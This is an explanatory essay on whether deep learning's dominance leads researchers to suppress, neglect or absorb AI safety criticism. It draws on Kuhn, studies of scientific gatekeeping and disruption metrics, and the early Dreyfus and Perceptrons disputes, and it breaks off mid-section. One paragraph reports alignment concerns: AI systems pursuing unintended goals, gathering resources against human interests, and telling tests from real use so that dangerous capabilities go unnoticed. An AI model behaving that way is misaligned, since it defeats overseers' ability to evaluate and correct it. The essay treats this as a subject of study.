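# Whether Dominant Machine Learning Paradigms Suppress or Absorb Safety Criticism

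## What would count as suppressing or absorbing safety criticism?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn to do tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since about 2012, one approach, deep learning, has displaced most of its rivals. Critics have warned for decades that AI systems could be unreliable, harm people or escape human control, and those warnings now apply mainly to deep learning. Its dominance has also raised the suspicion that researchers whose careers, tools and standards all depend on one approach will have trouble recognizing its flaws. To test that suspicion, we need to know how a field closed to criticism would behave differently from an open one that disagrees with its critics.

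### Deep learning and its rise

A deep learning model is a network of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in many layers. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over a very large number of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, gives the example of a network that processes images. Its early layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and its deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Nobody has to program those features in, which makes the method convenient but also means that the people who build a model cannot simply look up what it has learned.

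Researchers improve such models largely by scaling, which means enlarging the network, training it on more data and using more computing power for the training. Bengio and colleagues note that since early 2025 a growing share of the gains has come from refinements after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and datasets that anyone can use to score a method and compare it with others.

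Deep learning became prominent through ImageNet, a yearly contest in sorting images into 1,000 categories. According to Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8 percent. In 2012 one team entered a deep learning model, AlexNet, and won with an error rate of 16.4 percent, about ten points better than the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

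Deep learning became dominant in stages. Specialists in image recognition adopted it soon after 2012. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that helps a model pick out the parts of its input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. The transformer led to today's large language models, and most leading models now use it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned deep learning into a mass product. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

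### Paradigms and normal science

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how a field can be both productive and closed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used the word "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's work on motion, that draws enough people away from rival schools and leaves them problems to solve. The achievement supplies model problems and solutions, which give researchers a shared sense of what good work looks like. Kuhn called the research that follows "normal science" and described most of it as mopping up, in which scientists measure known quantities more exactly, bring theory and observation into closer agreement, and extend the theory to new cases.

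Kuhn compared work within a paradigm to solving puzzles. A jigsaw puzzle has a solution, and someone who fails to find it blames their own skill. Scientists who share a paradigm prefer problems they can expect to solve with the tools they have. Kuhn observed that some of the most pressing problems, such as how to secure a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He concluded that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important questions that its concepts and instruments cannot express.

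New ideas meet a similar barrier. Kuhn wrote that normal science "often suppresses fundamental novelties because they are necessarily subversive of its basic commitments". Lord Kelvin at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax. This can happen without anyone forbidding anything, because training shapes what people notice. Kuhn's illustration was an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed subjects one playing card at a time, including impossible cards such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, subjects almost always named the false cards as ordinary ones, without hesitating. Even with forty times the exposure they needed to recognize ordinary cards, they misidentified more than a tenth of the false ones.

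Kuhn saw value in this resistance, because a field that dropped its framework at every awkward result would never learn how much the framework could explain. In the eighteenth century, astronomers repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. The field kept the law, and in 1750 someone worked out how to apply it successfully. Resistance also makes the eventual challenge stronger. The people who notice an anomaly are those who know exactly what to expect, and an anomaly that experts have failed for years to explain away deserves attention. Kuhn therefore expected normal science to hold novelty back only for a time.

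The philosopher Karl Popper was much stricter than Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Popper thought a single reproducible anomaly was enough to reject a theory. A field that leaves a sound objection unanswered for ten years is evading it by Popper's standard, but may be working as it should by Kuhn's.

Machine learning fits Kuhn's picture only partly. Dotan and Milli point out that a commitment to deep learning organises research much as a paradigm does: people work on the problems it handles badly, adjust the model when it fails, and may blame a shortage of data or computing power before they blame the approach. But deep learning is not a theory about the world, and no theory predicts in detail what a large network will do. This weakens Kuhn's defence of resistance, which relies on precise expectations to expose anomalies. Researchers instead rely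 heavily on benchmark scores to spot anomalies, a role for benchmarks that Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace to pressure from US government funders in the 1980s. They may therefore never recognise a danger as an anomaly if it doesn't affect the scores.

Kuhn also admitted that he had said almost nothing about economic conditions outside science. A company that sells AI systems and employs the people who study them has reasons to resist criticism beyond any that eighteenth-century astronomers had.

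### Three kinds of safety criticism

Safety criticism is the claim that AI systems, or the ways people build them, create serious risks that the field neglects. The term covers at least three complaints, which rest on different evidence.

Some critics object to the methods. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a tradeoff in machine learning, in which computers could now learn models from data but people could no longer see what the computers had learned. These critics worry about robustness, which is how well a model performs when its inputs change or an attacker tampers with them, and about interpretability, which is whether anyone can explain the model's computation. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. They judged that existing techniques reduced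 such failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

Other critics object to what deployed systems do to people now, and they can often point to someone who has been harmed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy, the use of artists' work without consent and the concentration of power in private hands.

The remaining complaint is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Thinkers outside mainstream machine learning did much to develop the argument. As systems grow more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions without supervision. Training can reward the wrong behaviour, or instil a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended behaviour elsewhere. Systems with very different goals may also all try to gather resources, since resources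 help with almost any goal. If these claims are right, some advanced systems will work against human interests without anyone intending it. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems then lacked the capabilities for a true loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed.

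These complaints partly overlap. The same tool for reading a network's internal computations might expose a racial bias or a hidden goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "AI safety" should cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, and they present evidence that researchers often reserve the name for work on catastrophes caused by future systems. The definition affects who counts as an expert and whom policymakers consult. It also affects measurements of uptake, because a count of papers labelled "safety" will miss much of the work on bias and privacy.

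There is still good reason to keep the three complaints apart when tracing how a field treats its critics. Researchers can quickly turn a worry about robustness into a puzzle by disturbing the inputs and counting the extra errors. It is much harder to do this with a worry about the goals of a system that nobody has built. If Kuhn was right about puzzles, whether a field takes up a criticism should depend less on how serious it is than on how easily researchers can turn it into a problem they know how to score.

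### Five things a field can do with a criticism

Kuhn's term "suppresses" covers everything from a banned paper to a result that nobody found interesting. Distinguishing these cases matters here because the remedies and the blame differ.

| Outcome | What happens | What an outsider might observe |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Someone blocks the criticism through control of publication, jobs, funding or speech | An employer orders a paper withdrawn; a critic loses a post or signs away the right to speak |
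| Neglect | The criticism circulates freely, but people leave it unread, uncited or unanswered | Citations come mostly from the critic's own circle; nobody publishes a reply |
| Reasoned rejection | Researchers answer the criticism with evidence or argument and turn it down | Published rebuttals; experiments that test the claim and go against it |
| Selective absorption | Researchers take up the parts that fit existing methods and drop the rest | A new subfield or benchmark uses the critic's vocabulary, while release decisions stay as they were |
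| Full uptake | The field changes its goals, standards or decisions in the way the criticism asked | Conferences change their acceptance rules; a company delays or cancels a release and gives the criticism as its reason |

An invented case shows how suppressing criticism differs from absorbing it. Suppose an engineer at a software company studies a model that helps emergency-room nurses decide which patients to see first. The model makes a serious error on 4 percent of the tidy past cases in the standard benchmark, but the engineer finds that it does so on 12 percent of the hurried notes nurses really type. In a paper, the engineer claims that no fixed test can show such a model to be safe, because working conditions keep changing. The engineer also demands that companies run a six-month supervised trial in each hospital before they switch a model on.

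A company suppresses safety criticism if its lawyers refuse to let an engineer publish it and the engineer leaves under an agreement not to discuss the work. The scientific literature would contain no trace of this, and outsiders would learn of it only through a leak or a lawsuit. Known cases are therefore mostly ones where suppression partly failed, so they give a poor estimate of how common suppression is.

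Now suppose that the paper is published without obstruction, collects six citations in three years, four of them from the engineer's friends, and changes nothing. This is neglect, which can happen without ill intent because readers are busy with other things.

Reasoned rejection might still leave the paper widely cited. A second team might repeat the study in five hospitals, discover that a software fault had been cutting off the end of the nurses' notes, and find that the gap disappears once they fix it. Dozens of later papers might then cite the original as a warning about sloppy data handling. Judged by citations alone, the paper would look like a success, so the content of the replies matters more than their number. A reply that mocks the engineer's credentials without addressing the 12 percent figure would not qualify as reasoned rejection, however many people signed it.

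Observers are most likely to argue about selective absorption. Suppose the paper impresses researchers, and they build a benchmark of messy notes. Within two years the best models have an error rate of 3 percent on it, a workshop on clinical robustness meets annually, and nurses get better advice. Yet companies still release models based on test scores, without trials in hospitals. The paper argued that no fixed test is enough, and the field responded by building another one. The engineer might call this a hollow victory. A defender of the field could answer that it showed good judgement by keeping the part of the paper that data supported and setting aside an expensive demand that data did not support.

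With full uptake, companies adopt the hospital trials, and one of them shelves a finished product when its trial goes badly. That decision is better evidence of uptake than any statement of principle, because the company gave up a product it could have sold. But full uptake is not necessarily the right outcome. If the fault lay in the software all along, the trials delay a useful tool for no benefit.

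The same criticism can also have several of these outcomes at once. The engineer's employer might suppress the paper while a university group absorbs half of it and a health regulator adopts all of it. A judgment about "the field" therefore has to specify whose conduct it describes and during what period.

### Why low uptake proves little by itself

Suppose that after five years hardly anyone has taken up the engineer's paper, and no one outside the company knows why. The field may have united to resist its criticism, but the paper may also be wrong, and the colleagues who spotted the fault may not have thought it worth a published reply. Koch and Peterson write that after peer review, researchers normally settle what a claim is worth by building on it or ignoring it, and that early excitement can fade as they find the claim weaker or narrower than it first seemed.

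Researchers may also lack the tools to test the claim. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about risks from future AI capabilities relies on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A researcher might leave such a claim alone because no experiment would settle it, without believing it is false. That is a reasonable way to plan a career, but it can leave everyone else exposed to the risk. Policymakers face a version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

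The criticism may also be early. Even a successful claim can take years to spread if it is technically hard to adopt. In astronomy, the moon's motion and a small drift in Mercury's orbit both seemed to conflict with Newton's laws. The problem with the moon was resolved when someone applied the laws properly, while the problem with Mercury remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Before then, very few astronomers were willing to give up Newton's laws over either problem, so counting them would not have shown which objection was sound.

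Other evidence can distinguish between these explanations. An order to withdraw a paper is suppression even if the paper was mistaken, so suppression can be established without first settling the science. Neglect can be tested by comparing responses to two claims that rest on equally good evidence. If researchers answer the claim that supports the dominant method and ignore the one that challenges it, the quality of the evidence cannot explain the difference. If uptake of a criticism stays flat for years after strong new results support it, it also becomes hard to argue that the criticism merely came too early.

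## Do established scientific fields resist challengers?

Kuhn expected a paradigm to hold novelty back only for a time. The physicist Max Planck, who started quantum theory, was more pessimistic, writing in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up familiar with it, rather than because the opponents are convinced. People often shorten this claim to the joke that science advances one funeral at a time, and researchers call it Planck's principle.

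Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win acceptance because their opponents eventually die, not because those opponents are persuaded. If he was right, critics of deep learning could have good arguments and still wait decades for a hearing, and machine learning would be no worse than other fields. His remark can mean either that scientists become less willing to change their minds as they age, or that leading scientists discourage others from trying something new. Researchers have found much better evidence for the second.

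### Age and the acceptance of new theories

The most direct test is to check whether the scientists who accepted a once-contested theory were younger than those who rejected it. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond did this in 1978 for Darwin's theory of evolution, and the blog Nintil reports their results in a review of research on age and science. Ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted the theory. Those who had accepted it were 39.6 years old on average, compared with 48.1 for the holdouts. That gap fits Planck's principle, but ages varied widely within both groups, and age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance. Among those who accepted the theory, older scientists took no longer to do so than younger ones.

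Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, found a similar result for cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. A scholar's year of birth made a statistically significant difference (one that chance would rarely produce), but it also explained less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance. In geology, by contrast, senior scientists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, sooner than their juniors did. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, suggest that the senior scientists may have had broader experience or faced fewer career risks. If career risk was the reason, people with secure jobs might also be the first to support an unpopular warning.

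Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) conclude in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. Besides the study of Darwinism, they cite Geoffrey Gorham's 1991 article on the conversion of the physicist James Jeans and a 1995 note by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker revisiting Planck's principle. A single case such as Jeans can show that an opponent may change sides, but not how often this happens.

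The largest sample gives Planck more support. A chapter in the *Handbook of Genius*, which Nintil also reviews, covers 28 scientific controversies from 1543 to the 1960s and almost 4,000 scientists. Scientists younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea as those older than average, but the link varied widely between controversies. For Freud's psychoanalysis, the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means acceptance falls perfectly in line with age. For nineteenth-century efforts to refute spontaneous generation, the idea that life can arise from non-living matter, the correlation was +0.09, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 43.

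Most of these studies concern ideas that eventually won, so they probably understate resistance. If experts had suppressed a criticism at the start, there would have been no famous controversy to study. Azoulay and colleagues point out that ignoring a revolutionary theory on the scale of Darwin's puts scientists at a serious disadvantage once it has emerged. They expected personal influence to matter more in everyday science, where no single discovery forces everyone to choose a side.

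### What happens when a star scientist dies

In an article for the blog ProMarket, Azoulay and Graff Zivin trace their project to a bet in 2003. After a talk by a renowned scientist, Azoulay remarked that it must be amazing to work near such a person. Graff Zivin replied that the speaker "might well suck all the oxygen out of the room". To test this, they and Fons-Rosen studied what happened to areas of biomedical research when a leading figure died.

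The researchers began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the US academic workforce in the field, selected for research funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each scientist who died, the researchers took every article from the last five years of life on which the scientist was the last author, the position that normally goes to the head of the laboratory. For each article, an algorithm then found the articles closest in subject, using titles, abstracts and keywords but not citation or collaboration links. The researchers counted each cluster as a subfield. For example, a 1998 article on spore formation in yeast from the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz was grouped with 72 related articles.

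Research areas grow and fade even when no star dies, so the researchers compared the 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 control subfields whose stars were still alive. They matched the articles at the centre of these subfields by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the stars by age. One control for the Herskowitz article was a study of hepatitis C in the same journal and year. Publishing in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, which makes it more plausible that the deaths caused the later differences.

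Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to control subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The changes grew over time, and within five years the rise had fully offset the fall. Research grants from the US National Institutes of Health also fell by about 23 percent for collaborators and rose by about 12 percent for others. Non-collaborators' papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations increased by about 38 percent, but those in the bottom quarter didn't increase.

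Most of the growth came from outsiders who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield, though they were not necessarily new to science. They addressed its central questions using more recent ideas from other areas and tended not to build on the star's papers. This is good evidence that the star's presence had affected which ideas people pursued there.

The study is weaker evidence for the familiar picture of old scientists blocking the young. Stars who died relatively young accounted for most of the effect, which was small and uncertain for older stars. However, growth was strongest in subfields where the star's research had been losing momentum shortly before they died. The study also does not show that science as a whole was better off. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their new papers partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In their ProMarket article,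 Azoulay and Graff Zivin write that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared methods, and it draws no policy conclusion.

### Why outsiders stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues argue that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure and put their effort into other work. The data do not fit the idea that stars kept them out by using power over grants and journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three others edited journals.

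They split the subfields at the median of several characteristics to see where this deterrence was strongest. The table converts their estimates into percentages. From the third row on, it covers only subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars.

| Characteristic of the star or subfield | Change in outsiders' papers, below the median | Change in outsiders' papers, above the median |
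|---|---|---|
| Citations to the star's work | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| How closely the subfield's papers resemble one another | +22% | +7% |
| How often its papers cite others in the subfield | +17% | +10% |
| How often its researchers work in closed circles | +14% | +7% |
| Star's collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
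| Collaborators' share of the subfield's funding | +19% | +9% |

"Outsiders" here means researchers who had never written a paper with the star who died. Their work increased more when the star had been very prominent, which is consistent with prominence having kept them out. It increased less in subfields where researchers had settled on similar questions and methods or worked mainly with each other. This second finding matters most for a field like machine learning, where so many people now use one approach, but it is tentative because none of the differences is statistically significant, although all three measures of closeness point the same way. The estimates for funding panels suggest that a star's allies may sometimes control entry even though the star did not, but these are also uncertain because few stars had collaborators on the panels. The deaths did not determine which subfields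 were close-knit or well connected, so these comparisons can show only correlations.

Deterrence of this kind is hard to classify because the outsider never writes the paper, so nobody can suppress it in the strict sense or neglect it. A count of rejected papers or unanswered objections would miss the effect entirely. Azoulay and colleagues could detect it only because the star died and they could compare what followed with similar subfields.

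But the entrants in this study were not necessarily critics. They brought new tools to old questions, and the researchers found no sign that their work overturned what people in the subfield believed. A field that discourages newcomers may also discourage warnings about its own methods, but heeding a warning is different because it may require researchers to stop doing something that works. They may resist that even when no star scientist is present.

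The researchers caution against applying their biomedical findings to other sciences, because biomedical researchers mostly work in small, fairly independent subfields. They expect the rules for access to favour insiders in areas that need expensive, specialised equipment, and they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. Both points are relevant to leading AI models, which require very large amounts of computing power and are developed mainly in companies. The researchers also suggest that newcomers may face fewer obstacles in fields where people work alone or in very small groups, which could be true of the more theoretical parts of AI safety.

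### Crowded fields

New ideas may also have trouble spreading because there are too many of them. Chu and Evans (*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, 2021) studied about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, from 1960 to 2014. They argue that when thousands of papers appear each year, reviewers and readers cannot consider each on its merits, so they judge where a new paper belongs by relating it to well-known ones. Authors therefore learn to present their work as an extension of a famous paper. The new ideas also compete with each other, and none holds the field's attention long enough to spread.

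Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject each year and measured how much the order changed by the next year. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking stayed the same, and 0 would mean that one year's ranking did not help predict the next. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer.

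As electrical and electronic engineering grew, a larger share of citations went to its most-cited papers. When the field published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received 8.6 percent of citations and the least-cited half received 43.7 percent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent and the bottom half received slightly more than 20 percent.

New papers could still become famous in large fields, but they usually did so quickly. For papers published in 1980, Chu and Evans estimated that a successful one typically took nine years to reach the top 0.1 percent in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Readers in a small field could discover a paper gradually through other people's references, but in a very large field, a paper that didn't attract attention at once was unlikely ever to do so. This puts criticism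 at a disadvantage in large fields if its evidence takes years to accumulate.

Large fields also tend to be older, so age might explain the apparent effect of size. A young field may try many directions, find a good one and grow because of it. A stable list of classics would then be a cause of growth and a sign of health. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate size from age by comparing each subject with itself while controlling for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in annual papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of maturing. At that rate, growing from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18. The raw difference was 0.49, so more than half of it may reflect time or other differences between subjects. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes.

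They also found that experienced researchers in electrical engineering came to cite the most famous papers more often as the field grew. The size of the field at the time of writing mattered at least 16 times as much as its size when they entered it. This is quite unlike Planck's principle. If crowding makes people rely on familiar work, replacing them with a younger generation will not help, because the newcomers will face just as many papers.

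### Measuring disruption

Chu and Evans also reported that large fields produce a smaller share of disruptive papers, meaning papers that draw attention away from the work they build on. To identify these, they used the disruption index, which depends entirely on later citations. For any paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups:

- A is the number that cite the paper but none of the sources in its reference list.
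- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those sources.
- C is the number that cite at least one of those sources but not the paper.

The index is then

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

The disruption score, D, runs from −1 to 1. It is based on the idea that a truly new result makes its predecessors unnecessary, so people cite it alone. Suppose five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its sources, and three cite only the sources. Then D = (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3, and the paper counts as disruptive. Chu and Evans estimated that in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 49 percent of papers score above zero, compared with 27 percent in a field with 10,000 and 13 percent in a field with 100,000.

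Other researchers have since challenged what these scores mean. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) traces falling scores to the growing number of papers and their longer reference lists. In the example above, if 20 more papers cited the old sources simply because the field had more papers, the score would drop from 3/10 (0.3) to 3/30 (0.1), although nothing about the new paper had changed. A follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), adds that changes in citation habits can distort the trend further.

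Extra citations to old sources make a positive score smaller but cannot make it negative, so they cannot by themselves explain the fall from 49 to 13 percent in Chu and Evans's figures. Longer reference lists can explain it, because they can turn a positive score negative. If three of the five authors who cited only the new paper had room to cite one of its sources as well, A would be 2, B would be 5, and the score would be −0.3. The same discovery would then count as a development of existing work only because citation habits had changed. Chu and Evans's evidence on stable rankings does not use this index, so this objection does not apply to it and it deserves more weight.

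A separate dispute concerns papers for which a database lists no references. Because such a paper has no listed sources that later papers could also cite, it receives the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Michael Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that science was becoming less disruptive, and critics led by Holst replied that these records had produced the decline. In response, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original result using the critics' own statistical model and argues that the critics' data contained three times as many such records. It also counts nearly 100 studies that found a decline, some of which used text or economic data instead of citations. This substantially answers the complaint about missing references, but many of those studies use related citation measures and could share the same biases.

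Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the index altogether. Three later papers, too few to show a revolution, can give a paper a positive score. If two cite it without its sources and one cites both, D = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. They mainly criticize a 2026 *Science* study in which Cui and colleagues reported that scientists produce fewer highly disruptive papers as their careers progress. When Larrègue and Gingras added the missing country names to one of the study's graphs, Iraq came first, with 57.5 percent of papers scoring above zero, and Nigeria second, with 56 percent. China had 26.9 percent, although its researchers had similar career ages. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that high scores may reflect small or poorly funded research systems, or authors who cite local work instead of international classics.

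The country results make it hard to treat a positive index score as proof of originality. They also weaken the new evidence for Planck's principle, because a young scientist who cites differently would look more disruptive than an older one with equally original ideas. The index may still be useful for comparing papers within one field, where citation customs are more alike.

This dispute also shows how published criticism affects later research. Defenders of the index answered the objection about missing references with new analysis, as reasoned rejection requires. But researchers kept using the index despite objections to the measure itself. *Science* published Cui and colleagues' study three years after the warning about citation inflation, and Larrègue and Gingras found that the study used the standard version of the index. Researchers may keep using a disputed measure because it is a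 simple number that anyone can compute from a large database, though one dispute cannot show how often this happens.

### Incumbents during the rise of deep learning

Chu and Evans's data stop in 2014, two years after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Artificial intelligence was already one of the ten largest subjects they studied, but their data cover almost none of the period in which deep learning dominated it. Bao and colleagues cover that period but ask a different question. They took 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022.

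Bao and colleagues used a language-processing model to compare each researcher's new titles and abstracts each year with their earlier ones. They call the resulting similarity score, which runs from 0 to 100, persistence. Researchers who published more in the previous year tended to stay closer to their old work, and each additional paper was associated with about three more points of persistence. Researchers with more earlier citation success also stayed closer to their old work, but the effect was very small. Teams that had worked together for longer also changed less.

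As deep learning spread, researchers who kept to familiar work fell behind in citations. After 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in this persistence was associated with a drop of about 2.7 percentile points in how a researcher's papers ranked by citations. The drop was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew later. Persistent researchers still published more papers, so keeping to familiar work could be a sensible choice. The citation difference is also modest and somewhat uncertain. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar histories, the more persistent ones ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that chance could explain.

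Deep learning gained acceptance without an older generation of researchers having to die off first. In 2013, deep learning researchers founded their own conference, ICLR, and over the next decade the topics at NeurIPS and ICML moved steadily closer to those at ICLR. Established researchers were slower to adapt, but they did not keep the new approach out. However, deep learning's supporters could point to a large improvement on a benchmark that their rivals already accepted, an advantage that most safety criticism lacks.

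Persistence is also different from resistance to criticism. Someone who worked on neural networks before 2012 and kept doing so would count as persistent, despite having backed the winning side. The study shows how researchers adjusted to a successful rival, but it does not measure how deep learning researchers, once they had won, responded to people who said their methods were dangerous.

Journals may be more open to challengers than grant panels are. In their review of earlier research, Bao and colleagues report that grant panels tend to mark down novel proposals, while journal editors and reviewers can favour novel papers. A critic might therefore publish a warning without much trouble but fail to get the money to investigate it, and someone who looked only at publications would think the field was open.

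None of these researchers compared fields by how recently their dominant approach had won. Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of eminence, Chu and Evans measured the effect of field size, and Bao and colleagues followed a victory in only one field. Recent winners might dismiss critics because they remember how often critics had been wrong about them, or listen because they remember being outsiders. To find out, someone would have to identify when the dominant approach won in many fields and compare how each field treated criticisms of similar quality before and after.

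Chu and Evans's supplementary analysis provides the closest thing to evidence on whether fields are most rigid just after an approach becomes dominant and then relax. If they did, one might expect the ranking of top papers to become less stable over time. With the number of papers held constant, the ranking instead became slightly more stable each year, by about 0.006 on the correlation scale. But the analysis used calendar years, which do not show when any field's dominant approach took over, and a stable ranking is at best an indirect sign of how a field treats its critics.

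## How did earlier dominant schools of AI treat their critics?

Symbolic AI dominated the field before deep learning did. From the late 1950s until the 1980s, most leading researchers worked on programs that represent facts and goals as symbols and manipulate them by explicit rules. A symbolic chess program, for instance, lists possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the best. Koch and Peterson describe these years as a time of lavish government grants with little oversight, and of "unproductive tribalism" between rival camps. Memos, letters and interviews about four disputes from the period show how researchers responded to critics of their approach.

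### Dreyfus and the charge of alchemy

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess its AI programme. Brey (2001) writes that Dreyfus came to RAND through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, and that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, headed the programme.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with four forecasts that Simon had made in 1957: within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus compared these forecasts with the results. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent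 about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable system. In each area he saw an early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

Dreyfus argued that people handle context in a way that digital programs cannot. To judge a chess position, a program needs a definition of "danger". But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and what a capture would expose, and judging those things requires knowing which pieces are in danger. A program with a crude fixed definition plays badly, while one that tries to take everything into account reasons in a circle. A human player makes the definition only as exact as the situation requires. Dreyfus concluded that real progress would need a different kind of computer, and that the brain was the only known example. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and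 then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic, and he held back Hubert Dreyfus's paper for a time. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he then decided that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to withhold it, and the paper became a best seller.

The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus also taught. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, was contemptuous. He wrote that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong and that his conclusions were no better than those of "my maiden Aunt Agatha". But he also divided Dreyfus's position into three claims and answered each of them:

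- Dreyfus claimed that computers have limits in principle. Papert replied that this has no bearing on research unless someone can say where the limits are.
- Dreyfus claimed that the field had stagnated. Papert replied that he relied on old papers and counted only finished machines. The first aviators built whole aeroplanes, but the engineers working on supersonic airliners each solved one technical problem, and AI was maturing in the same way.
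- Dreyfus claimed that the limits were close. Papert replied that he asked whether computers could play chess, yes or no, when the useful question was how well they could play and with how much computing capacity. The failures of the first small machines revealed little about one with a million times their capacity.

Papert added that a computer had by then beaten Dreyfus himself at chess.

Despite the insults, the rejection was reasoned, and Papert was right that the limits were further off than Dreyfus thought. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four areas Dreyfus had called stagnant, all except problem solving. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

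Dreyfus had a better case against the methods of his time. After decades of disappointing work with hand-written rules, networks that learn from examples eventually succeeded at translation and image recognition. He had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a machine whose individual components do not carry out simple, easily described functions, which fairly describes a neural network. But those networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out.

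### What *Perceptrons* proved

When Papert wrote this rebuttal, he and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky had already spent several years on their own criticism of the perceptron, a trainable network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had presented in 1958 with funding from the US Navy. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that he repeatedly listed the perceptron's limits in print, including its failure to recognise a square that had moved to a different part of its field of view.

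A perceptron has a grid of input points, a middle layer of "association units" that each receive signals from some of those points, and an output unit. The output unit multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights, so researchers call the perceptron a single-layer network.

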